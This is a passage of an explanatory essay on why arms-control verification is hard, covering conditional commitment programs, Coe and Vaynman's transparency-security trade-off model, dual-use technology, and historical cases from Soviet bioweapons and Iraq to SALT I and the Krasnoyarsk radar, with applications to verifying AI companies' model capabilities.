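A conditional rule removes the obstacle. The strong country commits to admitting inspectors only if the first country has bound itself to offer 65% and leave the vulnerable site alone. The first country keeps 35% instead of the 20% it could expect from war. Both are better off because they avoid the losses of war. If the first country submits a different rule, it learns nothing.

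DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such rules can support any feasible outcome in which every party expects at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. That includes efficient outcomes. Simple disclosure cannot always achieve this, because a party that reveals its secret first has no protection against how the others use it.

Each party's rule depends on what the other's rule will do, so the rules could become circular. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by writing the rules as computer programs that simulate each other. Each program has a small chance of disclosing and cooperating without checking, which eventually ends the chain of simulations. A party can exploit this by cheating, but if the chance is 1%, it gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

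DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 were transparent enough, or able to commit firmly enough, for their result to apply. A party would have to prove that the program it shows actually governs its behaviour, and showing the program might reveal what it wants to hide. They suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies would inspect each other and report only the agreed results. Developers would probably have to coordinate in advance so that their systems could understand each other's commitments.

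AI companies could try a simpler version now. A trusted third party could hold one company's test results and release them only to rivals that had signed a promise not to speed up in response. But the promise would not be binding, and a rival could break it inside its own data centres. In the example where warning brings a benefit of 2.3, 23% of advanced labs would share a dangerous finding if they were sure the rival would keep its promise. If they expected the rival to break it half the time, only 8% would share, the same as with no promise.

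## Why inspection can threaten the party inspected

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's territorial dispute, a strong country keeps inspectors out even though they would confirm its strength, because they would also find its vulnerable site. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of exposure is the main reason rival states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

### The puzzle of closed doors

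In 2016 states spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries, or 2.2% of global output. Rivals could often save much of that money by agreeing in advance on the outcome an arms race would produce. Yet Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the usual explanation for failed arms deals, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, does not fully account for them, because a state can choose to let others see what it is doing. If it let inspectors go anywhere at any time, they would notice cheating immediately, and the other side would not need to trust it. There must also be a reason why states prefer an expensive arms race to allowing such inspections.

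Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection can threaten the party inspected because monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets a rival can exploit. This is the transparency-security trade-off. Gan's model of an AI pause leaves out this risk and counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman instead treat the expense of inspections as negligible next to the cost of weapons or war, and focus on what the inspectors learn. If they are right, making inspections cheaper will do little to reassure a state that fears revealing its secrets.

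### The players and the signal

In each round of the model, two states, a monitor and an arming side, divide something they both want. The monitor either offers a division or starts a conflict, which could be an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The arming side decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to try to arm.

Each attempt to arm has a cost and some chance of success. The monitor sees a success at once. If the attempt fails, the monitor receives a signal that may reveal it, but the signal never wrongly indicates that a complying side tried to arm. Inspection makes the signal more reliable. It may also improve the monitor's prospects in a conflict and worsen those of the arming side.

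The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Each round counts for 10% less than the one before (δ = 0.9), so a prize worth 1 per round is worth 10 in total. A conflict is worth 5.5 to the monitor and 4 to the arming side, and it destroys the remaining 0.5. An attempt to arm lowers the arming side's payoff by 0.5 (k) and succeeds 20% of the time (λ). Once armed, the arming side can expect 8.

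Without a deal, the arming side will try to arm, because the expected gain of 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 4) = 0.72 exceeds the cost of 0.5. The monitor foresees this and starts a conflict. Both sides would be better off with a deal that saved the 0.5 conflict destroys.

### A deal without inspection

In what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, the monitor relies on its own spies and satellites. It rewards the arming side with a better division than conflict would bring, and withdraws the reward if it detects an attempt to arm. The monitor can get 5.5 from conflict, so it will leave the arming side at most 10 − 5.5 = 4.5. Their Proposition 2 can be rearranged to say that a deal is possible if

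δD ≥ −k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)(τP + (1 − τ)D)]

Here D is the most the arming side can get from the deal (4.5), W is its value once armed (8), P is what it gets if the monitor catches it (4), and τ is the chance that the signal reveals a failed attempt. The left-hand side is the value of complying, and the right-hand side is the value of arming in secret.

Complying is worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. Arming in secret is worth 4.18 if the monitor never detects a failed attempt, and 3.82 if it always does. The two options are worth the same when the chance of detection is about 36%, so a closed deal needs at least that chance of detection. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

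The amount of monitoring required rises with the gain from cheating. By their reasoning, a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few secret weapons matter less when a rival already has 100. More monitoring is also required when a state could arm quickly, for example because it has an advanced nuclear industry.

### A deal with inspection

If the monitor's own intelligence detects only 20% of failed attempts, arming in secret is worth 4.11, more than the 4.05 from complying, so no closed deal is possible. Inspectors could raise the detection chance to 50%, but the deal would have to meet the two conditions in Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 3.

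The arming side must still prefer complying to arming in secret, which is the same condition as before with new values for τ, D and P. It must also prefer complying to expelling the inspectors and then arming openly. That second condition is

δD ≥ −k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)P₀]

where P₀ is the 4 that the arming side gets from a conflict fought with its doors closed. Expelling the inspectors gives the monitor immediate warning, but it also prevents the monitor from attacking while they are still inside.

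| | No inspection | Inspection reveals little else | Inspection reveals a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a failed attempt | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Monitor's value from conflict | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Arming side's value from conflict | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Most the monitor will leave the arming side | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Value of complying | 4.05 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Value of arming in secret | 4.11 | 3.93 | 3.71 |
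| Value of expelling inspectors, then arming | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Is a deal possible? | No | Yes | No |

In the middle column, complying is the arming side's best option. In the last column, the inspectors have learned so much that the monitor could get 5.9 from conflict. The monitor will not accept less than that in a deal, so it can offer at most 4.1, and the arming side does better by expelling the inspectors. Raising the detection chance above 56% would deter secret arming in this case, but the arming side would still prefer expelling the inspectors to complying, even if detection were perfect. With these numbers, no deal is possible once the monitor's value from conflict exceeds about 5.76. Coe and Vaynman call this upper limit on openness the security requirement.

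The two requirements conflict when more thorough inspections also reveal more secrets. Suppose the monitor's advantage grows in proportion to the improvement in detection above 20%, at the rates implied by the table. If inspection reveals little else, any chance of detection between about 39% and 97% supports a deal. If it reveals a lot, deterring secret arming requires at least a 68% chance of detection, but anything above 39% gives the monitor too much of an advantage, so no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

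A commitment problem on the monitor's side prevents the deal. The monitor would gain by promising not to exploit what its inspectors learn, but the arming side has no reason to believe the promise. DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional rules work because they bind the party that receives the information, but the monitor in this model cannot bind itself with such a rule.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed only whether each side was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. They assume that rounds are short, so neither side can arm far before the other can respond. With perfect monitoring, a side whose rival cheats is no worse off than if it had never signed, because it sees the cheating at once and can respond as well as it could have without a deal. Signing may also save both sides the expense of an arms race.

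In Coe and Vaynman's online appendix, each state can arm itself and inspect the other. A severe trade-off for either state is then enough to prevent a deal, even if the other could safely admit inspectors.

In the appendix, the arming side refuses inspection when there is no deal, even though everyone already knows it is arming. Its only reason is that inspection would weaken it in a conflict. Refusing inspection is therefore weak evidence of cheating, like refusing the audit that would expose trade secrets in the earlier signalling example.

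An offer to accept inspections can be just as uninformative when the side making it does not expect to have to honour it. According to the appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections during the Cold War that it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

### What makes the trade-off severe

The trade-off's severity depends partly on the activity a deal limits. Inspectors need more access when an activity is small, quick, spread over many sites or similar to permitted work. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants. Building the weapons is quick and could happen at many military bases, where a state could pass it off as testing ordinary explosives, so inspectors would need access to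 all those bases.

How much an inspection threatens the inspected party also depends on what else is at the site. Inspectors who visit a civilian plant in a country with a free press learn little that outsiders could not already find out. In a secretive state where the army owns the plant, a visit may reveal weaknesses in other weapons or even in the ruler's protection, as Iraq feared in the 1990s.

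The great powers encountered both problems between the world wars. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without inspections. These ships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new battleship. No such agreement limited armies or air forces, because conscripts could quickly become soldiers and a factory making airliners could switch to bombers.

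Inspection could have dealt with this. The Allies had inspected Germany closely after the First World War, and Britain and France thought it had worked. But in the early 1930s Britain did not want inspectors to see how low its own stocks of war material had fallen. Its ministers worried most that France, a friendly country that relied on Britain's guarantee against German attack, might stop believing in that guarantee. An AI company could have a similar reason to refuse an audit if the results might show investors or customers that it was further behind than they thought.

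Inspecting an unreleased AI model seems likely to involve a severe trade-off between verifying what it can do and protecting the company's lead. An evaluator has to use the model to find out its capabilities, and a thorough evaluator may also need to know how the company trained it. A competitor with that knowledge could catch up faster, a commercial gain comparable to a better position in a conflict.

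Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could ease the problem by inspecting a site and reporting only whether the state had complied. Both sides would have to trust the third party to report a violation and to keep everything else secret, even from spies in its own ranks. Better sensors can also help, because a state that can detect cheating from outside does not need to send inspectors. Satellites made this possible for some Cold War agreements, including SALT I.

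Another possibility is to make an agreement easier to check by limiting more than the dangerous activity. Between the world wars, the powers could in theory have banned all motor vehicles, and spies could have checked the ban without having to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. But the ban would have deprived everyone of cars and lorries. A ban on all large AI training runs would also be easier to check than a ban on dangerous ones, but it would prevent useful models from being trained too.

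### Technology with civilian and military uses

Almost all technologies have both civilian and military uses, but some are harder to inspect than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the difference by how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military use from its civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need to look more closely if the two uses are hard to distinguish. Wide use makes inspection riskier for the party inspected, because inspectors are more likely to learn about that party's other weapons or products.

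They classified 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. States reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships. Many agreements relied on spying or on tightly restricted inspections. |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Some agreements had intrusive inspections, but in three cases there was no agreement. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones. The only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems. |

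Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right category the "dead zone". Space technology moved into it during the 1970s, as satellites came into wider military and civilian use and spacecraft became able to dock with other objects in orbit. A craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting spacecraft could reveal too much about other American systems.

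Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses and is usually separate from other industries, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West German nuclear plants, but raised no concern about wider military secrets. They also thought inspections would assure the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb, and so give the Soviets less reason to attack.

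Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. A military AI system may look the same as a civilian one until somebody examines its inner workings, and AI will be part of so many weapons and products that states will not allow the examination. They suggest that states limit how they use AI instead of what they build, because others can observe the effects of an action. But others would detect a violation only after it had done damage, so this approach is a poor substitute for a threshold pledge, which is meant to bring in precautions before anyone is harmed.

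Their historical evidence supports this forecast only indirectly. They studied weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors. Much of AI belongs in this second group. They acknowledge that states had little to gain from limiting such technologies, so the lack of agreements does not show that inspection was the obstacle. The dead zone also contains only five cases, and the researchers relied on their own judgment to classify each one.

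Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about a narrower target, a state project to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost all mental tasks). They argue that such a project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, which would put it in the category with the best prospects for agreement.

This is plausible for a secret government programme with its own data centres, but less plausible if superintelligence emerges from the next commercial model, trained on the same chips by the same staff as the last one. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a state might attack a rival's data centres and chip factories to stop it from winning the race. Inspectors checking for a forbidden project would learn where those targets were and how to disable them, so the trade-off could be severe even if the project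 was easy to recognise.

### Other explanations for the lack of agreements

Many scholars blame domestic politics for the failure of arms control, because hawks reject any deal that they think the enemy could cheat on. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have this power only because inspections that detect cheating can also expose information that threatens the inspected state's security. If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, both states could accept whatever level of inspection the most suspicious group demanded, and the hawks' objection would disappear.

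Others argue that states want superiority, and would lose it by agreeing to limits. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), notes that scholars disagree about what arms control is for. Coe and Vaynman cite his finding that the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state that wants superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. If both sides can foresee who would win an arms race, they can agree on that result without paying for the race.

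Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, objects more broadly that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order while the United States wants to preserve it. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal can benefit both sides by avoiding the waste of a conflict, even though their interests in what they are dividing are completely opposed.

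These replies show that a deal is possible in principle, but they depend on assumptions that may not hold. Both sides in the model know the costs and likely results of a conflict, so they agree on what a fair deal would be. Real rivals may each expect to win. Some hawks may also oppose a deal however much inspectors can see, because they profit from military spending or refuse any concession to an enemy.

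The historical evidence does not settle how much the trade-off explains. Coe and Vaynman found it in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But it arose in only some of the negotiations, and other obstacles were present too, so that figure does not measure how much spending it caused. The interwar record is stronger evidence, because the same governments limited the weapons they could check from outside and failed to limit the ones that required inspectors. Coe and Vaynman found little evidence in the official records that governments had chosen to limit offensive weapons and spare defensive ones.

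Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role, though partly as something that helps arms control. *Enemies in Agreement* argues that political upheaval can make a deal more likely by making a rival harder to predict. A state that was sure its rival would cheat may begin to think the rival might comply, and risk an agreement with strict inspections. A state that trusted an informal understanding may become less sure of it and ask for a written agreement with light monitoring. In both cases the expected benefit of a deal has changed, even though the military secrets at risk may be the same.

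## Four arms-control cases: Soviet bioweapons, Iraq, SALT I and the INF Treaty

The four arms-control cases in this section span 1972 to 2019. They range from a weapons treaty with no inspections to one that kept foreign inspectors at the gates of a missile factory for 13 years. The cases show how long a state can hide a breach, and how hard it may be for a disarmed state to prove that it has no weapons left. The table's last column gives the detection lag.

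| Case | What outsiders struggled to see | How they could look | How long they took to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bioweapons, from 1972 | Work inside closed laboratories | Spies and defectors | 17 years from the signing of the treaty to a defector's account |
| Iraq, from 1991 | Hidden weapons, and later their absence | UN inspectors, satellites and defectors | 4 years to confirm a bioweapons programme, 13 to confirm disarmament |
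| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | The purpose of a radar or silo | Satellites | A few years for a forbidden radar |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | The range of a new missile | Inspectors until 2001, then satellites and other intelligence | About 6 years from the first tests to a public accusation |

### Soviet bioweapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, which took effect in 1975 and gave nobody the right to inspect. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A violator was therefore unlikely to be caught or heavily punished.

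Satellites could do little to fill the gap, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and the building looks the same from above in either case.

Around the time the convention took effect, the Soviet government greatly enlarged its weapons programme. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, which looked from the outside like a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

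The outside world got its best early clue about the Soviet bioweapons program by accident, when an anthrax epidemic struck Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979. The city had 1.2 million people and a military microbiology laboratory called Compound 19. Western newspapers reported the epidemic early in 1980. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, while American agencies blamed spores from the laboratory.

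In 1988, two Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak visited the United States. They described 96 cases, 64 of them fatal, and attributed them all to eating contaminated meat. Several of the scientists who heard them found the Soviet account plausible but wanted more evidence. Four of those scientists later helped to disprove it.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports on visits the team was finally able to make to the city in 1992 and 1993. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used a government list of families due compensation, interviews with relatives, gravestones and notes that pathologists had kept.

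The investigators then worked out where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April 1979. Sixty of them had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, one of them 50 km away.

The map also helped date the release to Monday 2 April. Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve classes inside it that began that day. The wind blew from the laboratory along the strip from early morning until evening, but fewer than 2% of the weather readings for the rest of the month showed a wind from that direction. According to an account from UTMB, a medical university in Texas, a maintenance worker had taken a filter out of an air vent and nobody replaced it before production resumed.

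The Soviet figure of 64 deaths was close to the 66 that Meselson and colleagues counted, but the Soviet government lied about the cause. Outsiders could check the cause only by visiting the city, which they could not do for 13 years.

People who had worked in the wider programme revealed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described what he knew. The American and British governments privately confronted Moscow, and in 1991 their experts visited several Biopreparat sites, where their hosts still denied everything.

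In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, acknowledged that work had continued in breach of the convention and ordered it to stop. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and in May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted military work caused the outbreak. The head of his own disarmament committee still expressed doubt that the anthrax came from the laboratory.

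The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, but many Soviet officials assumed that it was cheating too. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist, visited American sites in December 1991, 22 years after the renunciation, and later wrote that he found no sign of a weapons programme.

Russia, the United States and Britain agreed in September 1992 to visit each other's biological sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. Foreign inspectors never entered Russia's main military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would endanger military and commercial secrets without catching cheats. The trade-off between transparency and security was still an obstacle to inspections a decade after the Cold War.

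The Soviet case is strong evidence that a state can break an unverified pledge for many years, even when thousands of people know about it, but weaker evidence that inspections would have prevented the breach. Soviet leaders might have refused to sign a treaty that allowed inspections, and the visitors in 1991 saw some of the buildings but could not force the Soviets to admit the breach.

The Soviet case also does not show how common such cheating is. Outsiders learned about the programme through an accident, a defector and the collapse of the Soviet government. A smaller programme in a country without such misfortunes might never have become public. The number of known violations of any treaty is therefore a minimum, and nobody can say how much higher the true number is.

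### Iraq's hidden weapons

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. International inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq declared, but much of its weapons programme was at undeclared sites. After the war, inspectors found a far bigger programme than outsiders had expected.

In April 1991 the UN Security Council set ceasefire terms that required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range above 150 km, under international supervision. Iraq could not freely export oil until it complied.

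The fullest account of what Iraq did next comes from the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion and questioned its captured leaders. The CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), a chapter of the group's report, says that Iraq at first declared parts of its chemical and missile programmes and hid its nuclear and biological ones. In the early months, UN inspectors often announced their destination 24 hours in advance, so officials could move incriminating material out before the visit and bring it back afterwards.

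Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, expected sanctions to last three years at most, so hiding weapons seemed a reasonable gamble. But the inspections were more thorough than he expected, and in July 1991 he ordered his son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons industries, to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons.

Iraq had got rid of much of what it had promised to give up, but by failing to document this destruction, it lost its best means of proving it. One of Saddam's advisers later said the decision had done Iraq as much harm as the invasion of Kuwait.

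Iraq was still hiding a biological programme, and inspectors suspected it. According to the covering message to the Survey Group's report, published by the CIA (2004), Iraq offered in the summer of 1995 to satisfy the chief UN inspector, Rolf Ekeus, about biological weapons if he reported favourably on missiles and chemical weapons. Ekeus did so, and on 1 July Iraq admitted that it had made germs in bulk but denied having put them into weapons.

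On 9 August, Kamel fled to Jordan, probably because of a family feud. The Iraqi government did not know what he would reveal, so it withdrew its latest "full, final, and complete" declaration and admitted to a larger biological programme. It also led Ekeus to Kamel's chicken farm, where he found boxes of secret weapons documents.

Security officers had been hiding these papers since 1991. After Kamel fled, they had burned about a quarter of them before somebody thought of using the rest to blame him. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as if someone had thrown dirt over them to suggest they had been there for years.

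The documents were genuine, and the Iraqi government considered releasing them an act of cooperation. But the documents also proved that its earlier declarations were false. The inspectors concluded that Iraq's top leaders had organised the deception, and began searching senior officials' offices for more papers. The Survey Group found that Iraq's leaders came to associate cooperation with closer scrutiny, longer sanctions and the threat of war.

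When a state that has broken a pledge decides to come clean, evidence that it is complying now may also show that it lied before. Outsiders have good reason to be suspicious, but if they respond only with suspicion, the state has little reason to disclose anything else.

### Why nobody believed that Iraq had disarmed

After 1995 the Iraqi government made weapons scientists sign promises to hand over any documents they had at home, and the penalty for keeping them could be death. Steps like this would have been reassuring from a more trusted government, but outsiders could not easily tell whether Iraq's orders were sincere or another deception.

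In 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors. They left in December, just before four days of American and British bombing, and UN inspectors did not return until late 2002. In the meantime, American intelligence agencies continued to report that Iraq had active weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman write that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden its weapons so well in the past that analysts did not expect to find direct evidence, and finding none did little to reassure them.

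Iraq's past success at hiding weapons made its later lack of them harder to prove, and Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst is 90% sure Iraq has forbidden weapons and thinks a search would have an 80% chance of missing them. If the search finds nothing, the analyst's estimate falls only to 88%. If Iraq were bad at hiding weapons and that chance were only 10%, the same result would lower the estimate to 47%.

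The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Survey Group then had about 1,600 staff and a list of more than 500 suspect sites, according to *Finding the Truth* by Duelfer, who led the later part of the search. The group found no stockpiles, but it did find some activities and materials that Iraq should have declared. In October 2004, Duelfer told the US Senate that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 war (Kerr, *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*).

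This evidence is imperfect because looters had reached many of the sites first and the captured officials had reason to play down their own part. But a search on this scale, by governments that had expected to find weapons, makes large hidden stockpiles very unlikely.

The group also concluded that Saddam meant to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. He had told his scientists to preserve the plans in their minds, and former aides expected him to do it, although investigators found no written plan for a restart. American officials were wrong about the weapons but had some grounds for distrusting his intentions. Even a perfect count of Iraq's weapons would not have shown what he would do after the inspectors left.

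Iraq seems to have had little to hide, yet it kept obstructing inspectors despite the serious consequences. The Survey Group attributed this mainly to Saddam's fear of Iran, which he considered his most dangerous enemy. He wanted sanctions lifted, which required proof that he had disarmed, but he also wanted Iran to think he might still have chemical or biological weapons. He believed Iran was more cautious because the inspectors had not reached a firm conclusion. According to RFE/RL, many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether their country had such weapons.

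Coe and Vaynman think investigators gave too much weight to this bluff. Drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Saddam mainly feared for his life. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact plotters. Thorough inspections had to include his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but searching them would also reveal how his guards protected him. The Special Security Organization, which hid the weapons programmes, also guarded him.

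Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved the palaces or the security organisation. This pattern fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation, but it would also fit a government hiding weapons in its best-guarded buildings, which is how many American officials read it. Captured recordings are better evidence because they show what worried Iraqi leaders when they thought outsiders could not hear them. In the recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest demands would endanger the regime.

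Fear of Iran and fear of assassination could both have influenced Saddam. According to the Survey Group's covering message, a collision between the inspectors and his bodyguards was "obvious and unavoidable" if both groups did their jobs as fully as possible. Either fear would have led him to turn inspectors away whether or not he had weapons.

Coe and Vaynman go further, arguing that without the danger to Saddam, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. That is hard to establish, because Saddam would still have wanted to keep Iran uncertain about his weapons, and even in late 2002 he thought an American invasion unlikely. The covering message suggests that he might have stayed in power without the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had nothing to do with the quality of the inspections.

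Weapons inspectors achieved a great deal in Iraq, though the case is sometimes cited as a failure of inspection. Their unexpected thoroughness led Saddam to destroy weapons in 1991, and they supervised the destruction of his remaining biological weapons plants in 1996. But they could not convince the United States that nothing was left.

### How South Africa proved that it had disarmed

South Africa also destroyed its weapons before inspectors could see them. President F. W. de Klerk ended the nuclear programme in 1990, and technicians took apart the country's six bombs and the parts of a seventh. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 but did not disclose the bombs until March 1993. Like Iraq, it had destroyed many of its most sensitive papers, including weapon designs.

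South Africa had kept the daily operating records of its uranium enrichment plant and let the International Atomic Energy Agency study them. The inspectors used the records to estimate how much bomb-grade uranium the plant could have produced, then compared the estimate with the stock South Africa had declared. President F. W. de Klerk also invited them to visit any site they wanted, and they interviewed people who had worked on the bombs.

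The agency found the declared amount consistent with what the plant could have made, and saw no sign that South Africa had kept any material for weapons. It acknowledged that such a calculation always leaves some uncertainty. Even so, a few months of inspections after the 1993 announcement provided assurance that years of inspections in Iraq had not.

The records explain much of the difference, but not all of it. Uranium is easier to account for than bacteria, because a state needs a large plant to enrich uranium, whereas it can grow a new stock of bacteria from a small sample. South Africa also had much less to fear from openness. The Cold War was over, its government was negotiating the end of apartheid and wanted to end the country's isolation, and no foreign power was using inspections to plot against its president.

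South Africa's case therefore shows what convincing proof of disarmament can look like, but not that Saddam could have provided it safely. It also shows the value of records that a state keeps while running a program it later gives up, because South Africa could not have produced believable daily plant records in 1993 if nobody had written them while the plant was operating.

### SALT I and the limits of what satellites can count

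In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, about the pressure he was under to build more missiles and defences against them. According to Perkovich's *No Losers*, Johnson warned that if each side responded to the other, both would face "colossal costs" without making their people much safer. His letter started the process that led to two agreements in May 1972.

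SALT I, the first product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers for five years. These launchers were silos in the ground and tubes on submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country to defend only two areas against missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each.

Neither SALT I agreement provided for inspectors. Each side would monitor the other by "national technical means", a diplomatic term for satellites and other remote sensors. Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with a similar freeze that the United States proposed in 1964 without success. In their account, the main change by the time of SALT I was that satellites had become good enough to replace inspections.

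The SALT I negotiators limited things that satellites could count. A silo is large, takes a long time to build and cannot move. A submarine is harder to follow at sea, but it spends months under construction in a known shipyard.

The two countries also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or block their view through deliberate concealment. If a state covered a row of silos to hide them, the covering itself would be a breach, and the other side would not have to prove that anything illegal was underneath.

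Satellite images could still leave doubt about what a structure was for. In 1973 American analysts noticed new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases, which would have broken the freeze if they were for missiles. Soviet officials said they were underground control posts, and the Americans eventually agreed. Soviet officials in turn complained about shelters that crews had put over American silos during construction, and the United States later made the shelters smaller.

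The two sides handled these complaints in a permanent joint commission. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that later agreements between the two countries had similar bodies. The commission let an innocent party explain itself privately before a false alarm became a crisis.

But the limits left out things that satellites could not count, most importantly the number of warheads inside each missile. Both countries kept fitting missiles with several warheads apiece, so their arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed within the agreement. Other weapons spending also continued. Perkovich quotes Senator Stuart Symington's 1972 complaint that the administration was using the talks to press Congress for "heavy additional arms expenditures".

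Concealment also became harder to define when it involved data. The Soviet Union encrypted the radio signals its missiles sent back during tests. Unencrypted, these signals would have helped the Americans measure what the missiles could do. Egel and Vaynman count this encryption as a violation of SALT II, the 1979 successor to SALT I. That agreement banned encryption only when it impeded verification, so the two sides could disagree about which signals verification required.

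### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The best-known dispute about the ABM Treaty was over a radar. A country that wanted to defend its whole territory against missiles would need large inland radars to guide its interceptors, and such radars take years to build. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outwards, so that neither side could prepare a national defence and complete it quickly after leaving the treaty.

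In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed anywhere.

Satellites had shown where the radar was and which way it faced, but not its purpose, which determined whether the treaty's exception for space tracking applied. The dispute lasted six years. The Soviet government let American congressmen visit the site in 1987, admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty, and then dismantled it.

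Many people in Washington had wanted to leave the treaty or to refuse new ones until the Soviet Union corrected its violations, but the United States did neither. Egel and Vaynman note that while the dispute was still open, the two countries began negotiating both the INF Treaty and START I, a treaty to reduce long-range weapons, and signed the INF Treaty.

This was a mild response to a clear breach, but the unfinished radar gave the Soviet Union little immediate advantage. The United States had found it early enough to protest for years and still have time to respond if the Soviet Union began to build the rest of a national defence. Construction was too slow to produce the kind of secret lead that rewards a violator in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

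Even with good monitoring, either party could leave openly. The ABM Treaty survived a secret Soviet breach, but the United States withdrew in 2002, when its interests had changed and it wanted to build defences against missiles from states such as Iran and North Korea. Perkovich says Russia was complying at the time.

SALT I and the ABM Treaty support the idea that pledges last longer when they limit things that others can see, but they do not show that visibility alone produced the treaties. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that the ABM Treaty won support from people with different aims. Some wanted fewer weapons, some wanted to make a surprise attack less attractive, and others hoped to preserve an American advantage. Satellites made it possible to check compliance, but the treaty also needed the support of these groups.

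The compliance record also has a gap. Analysts know about the silos and radars that satellites photographed. A violation that satellites could not photograph might be missing from the record, just as a secret laboratory would be.

### How the INF Treaty narrowed its inspections

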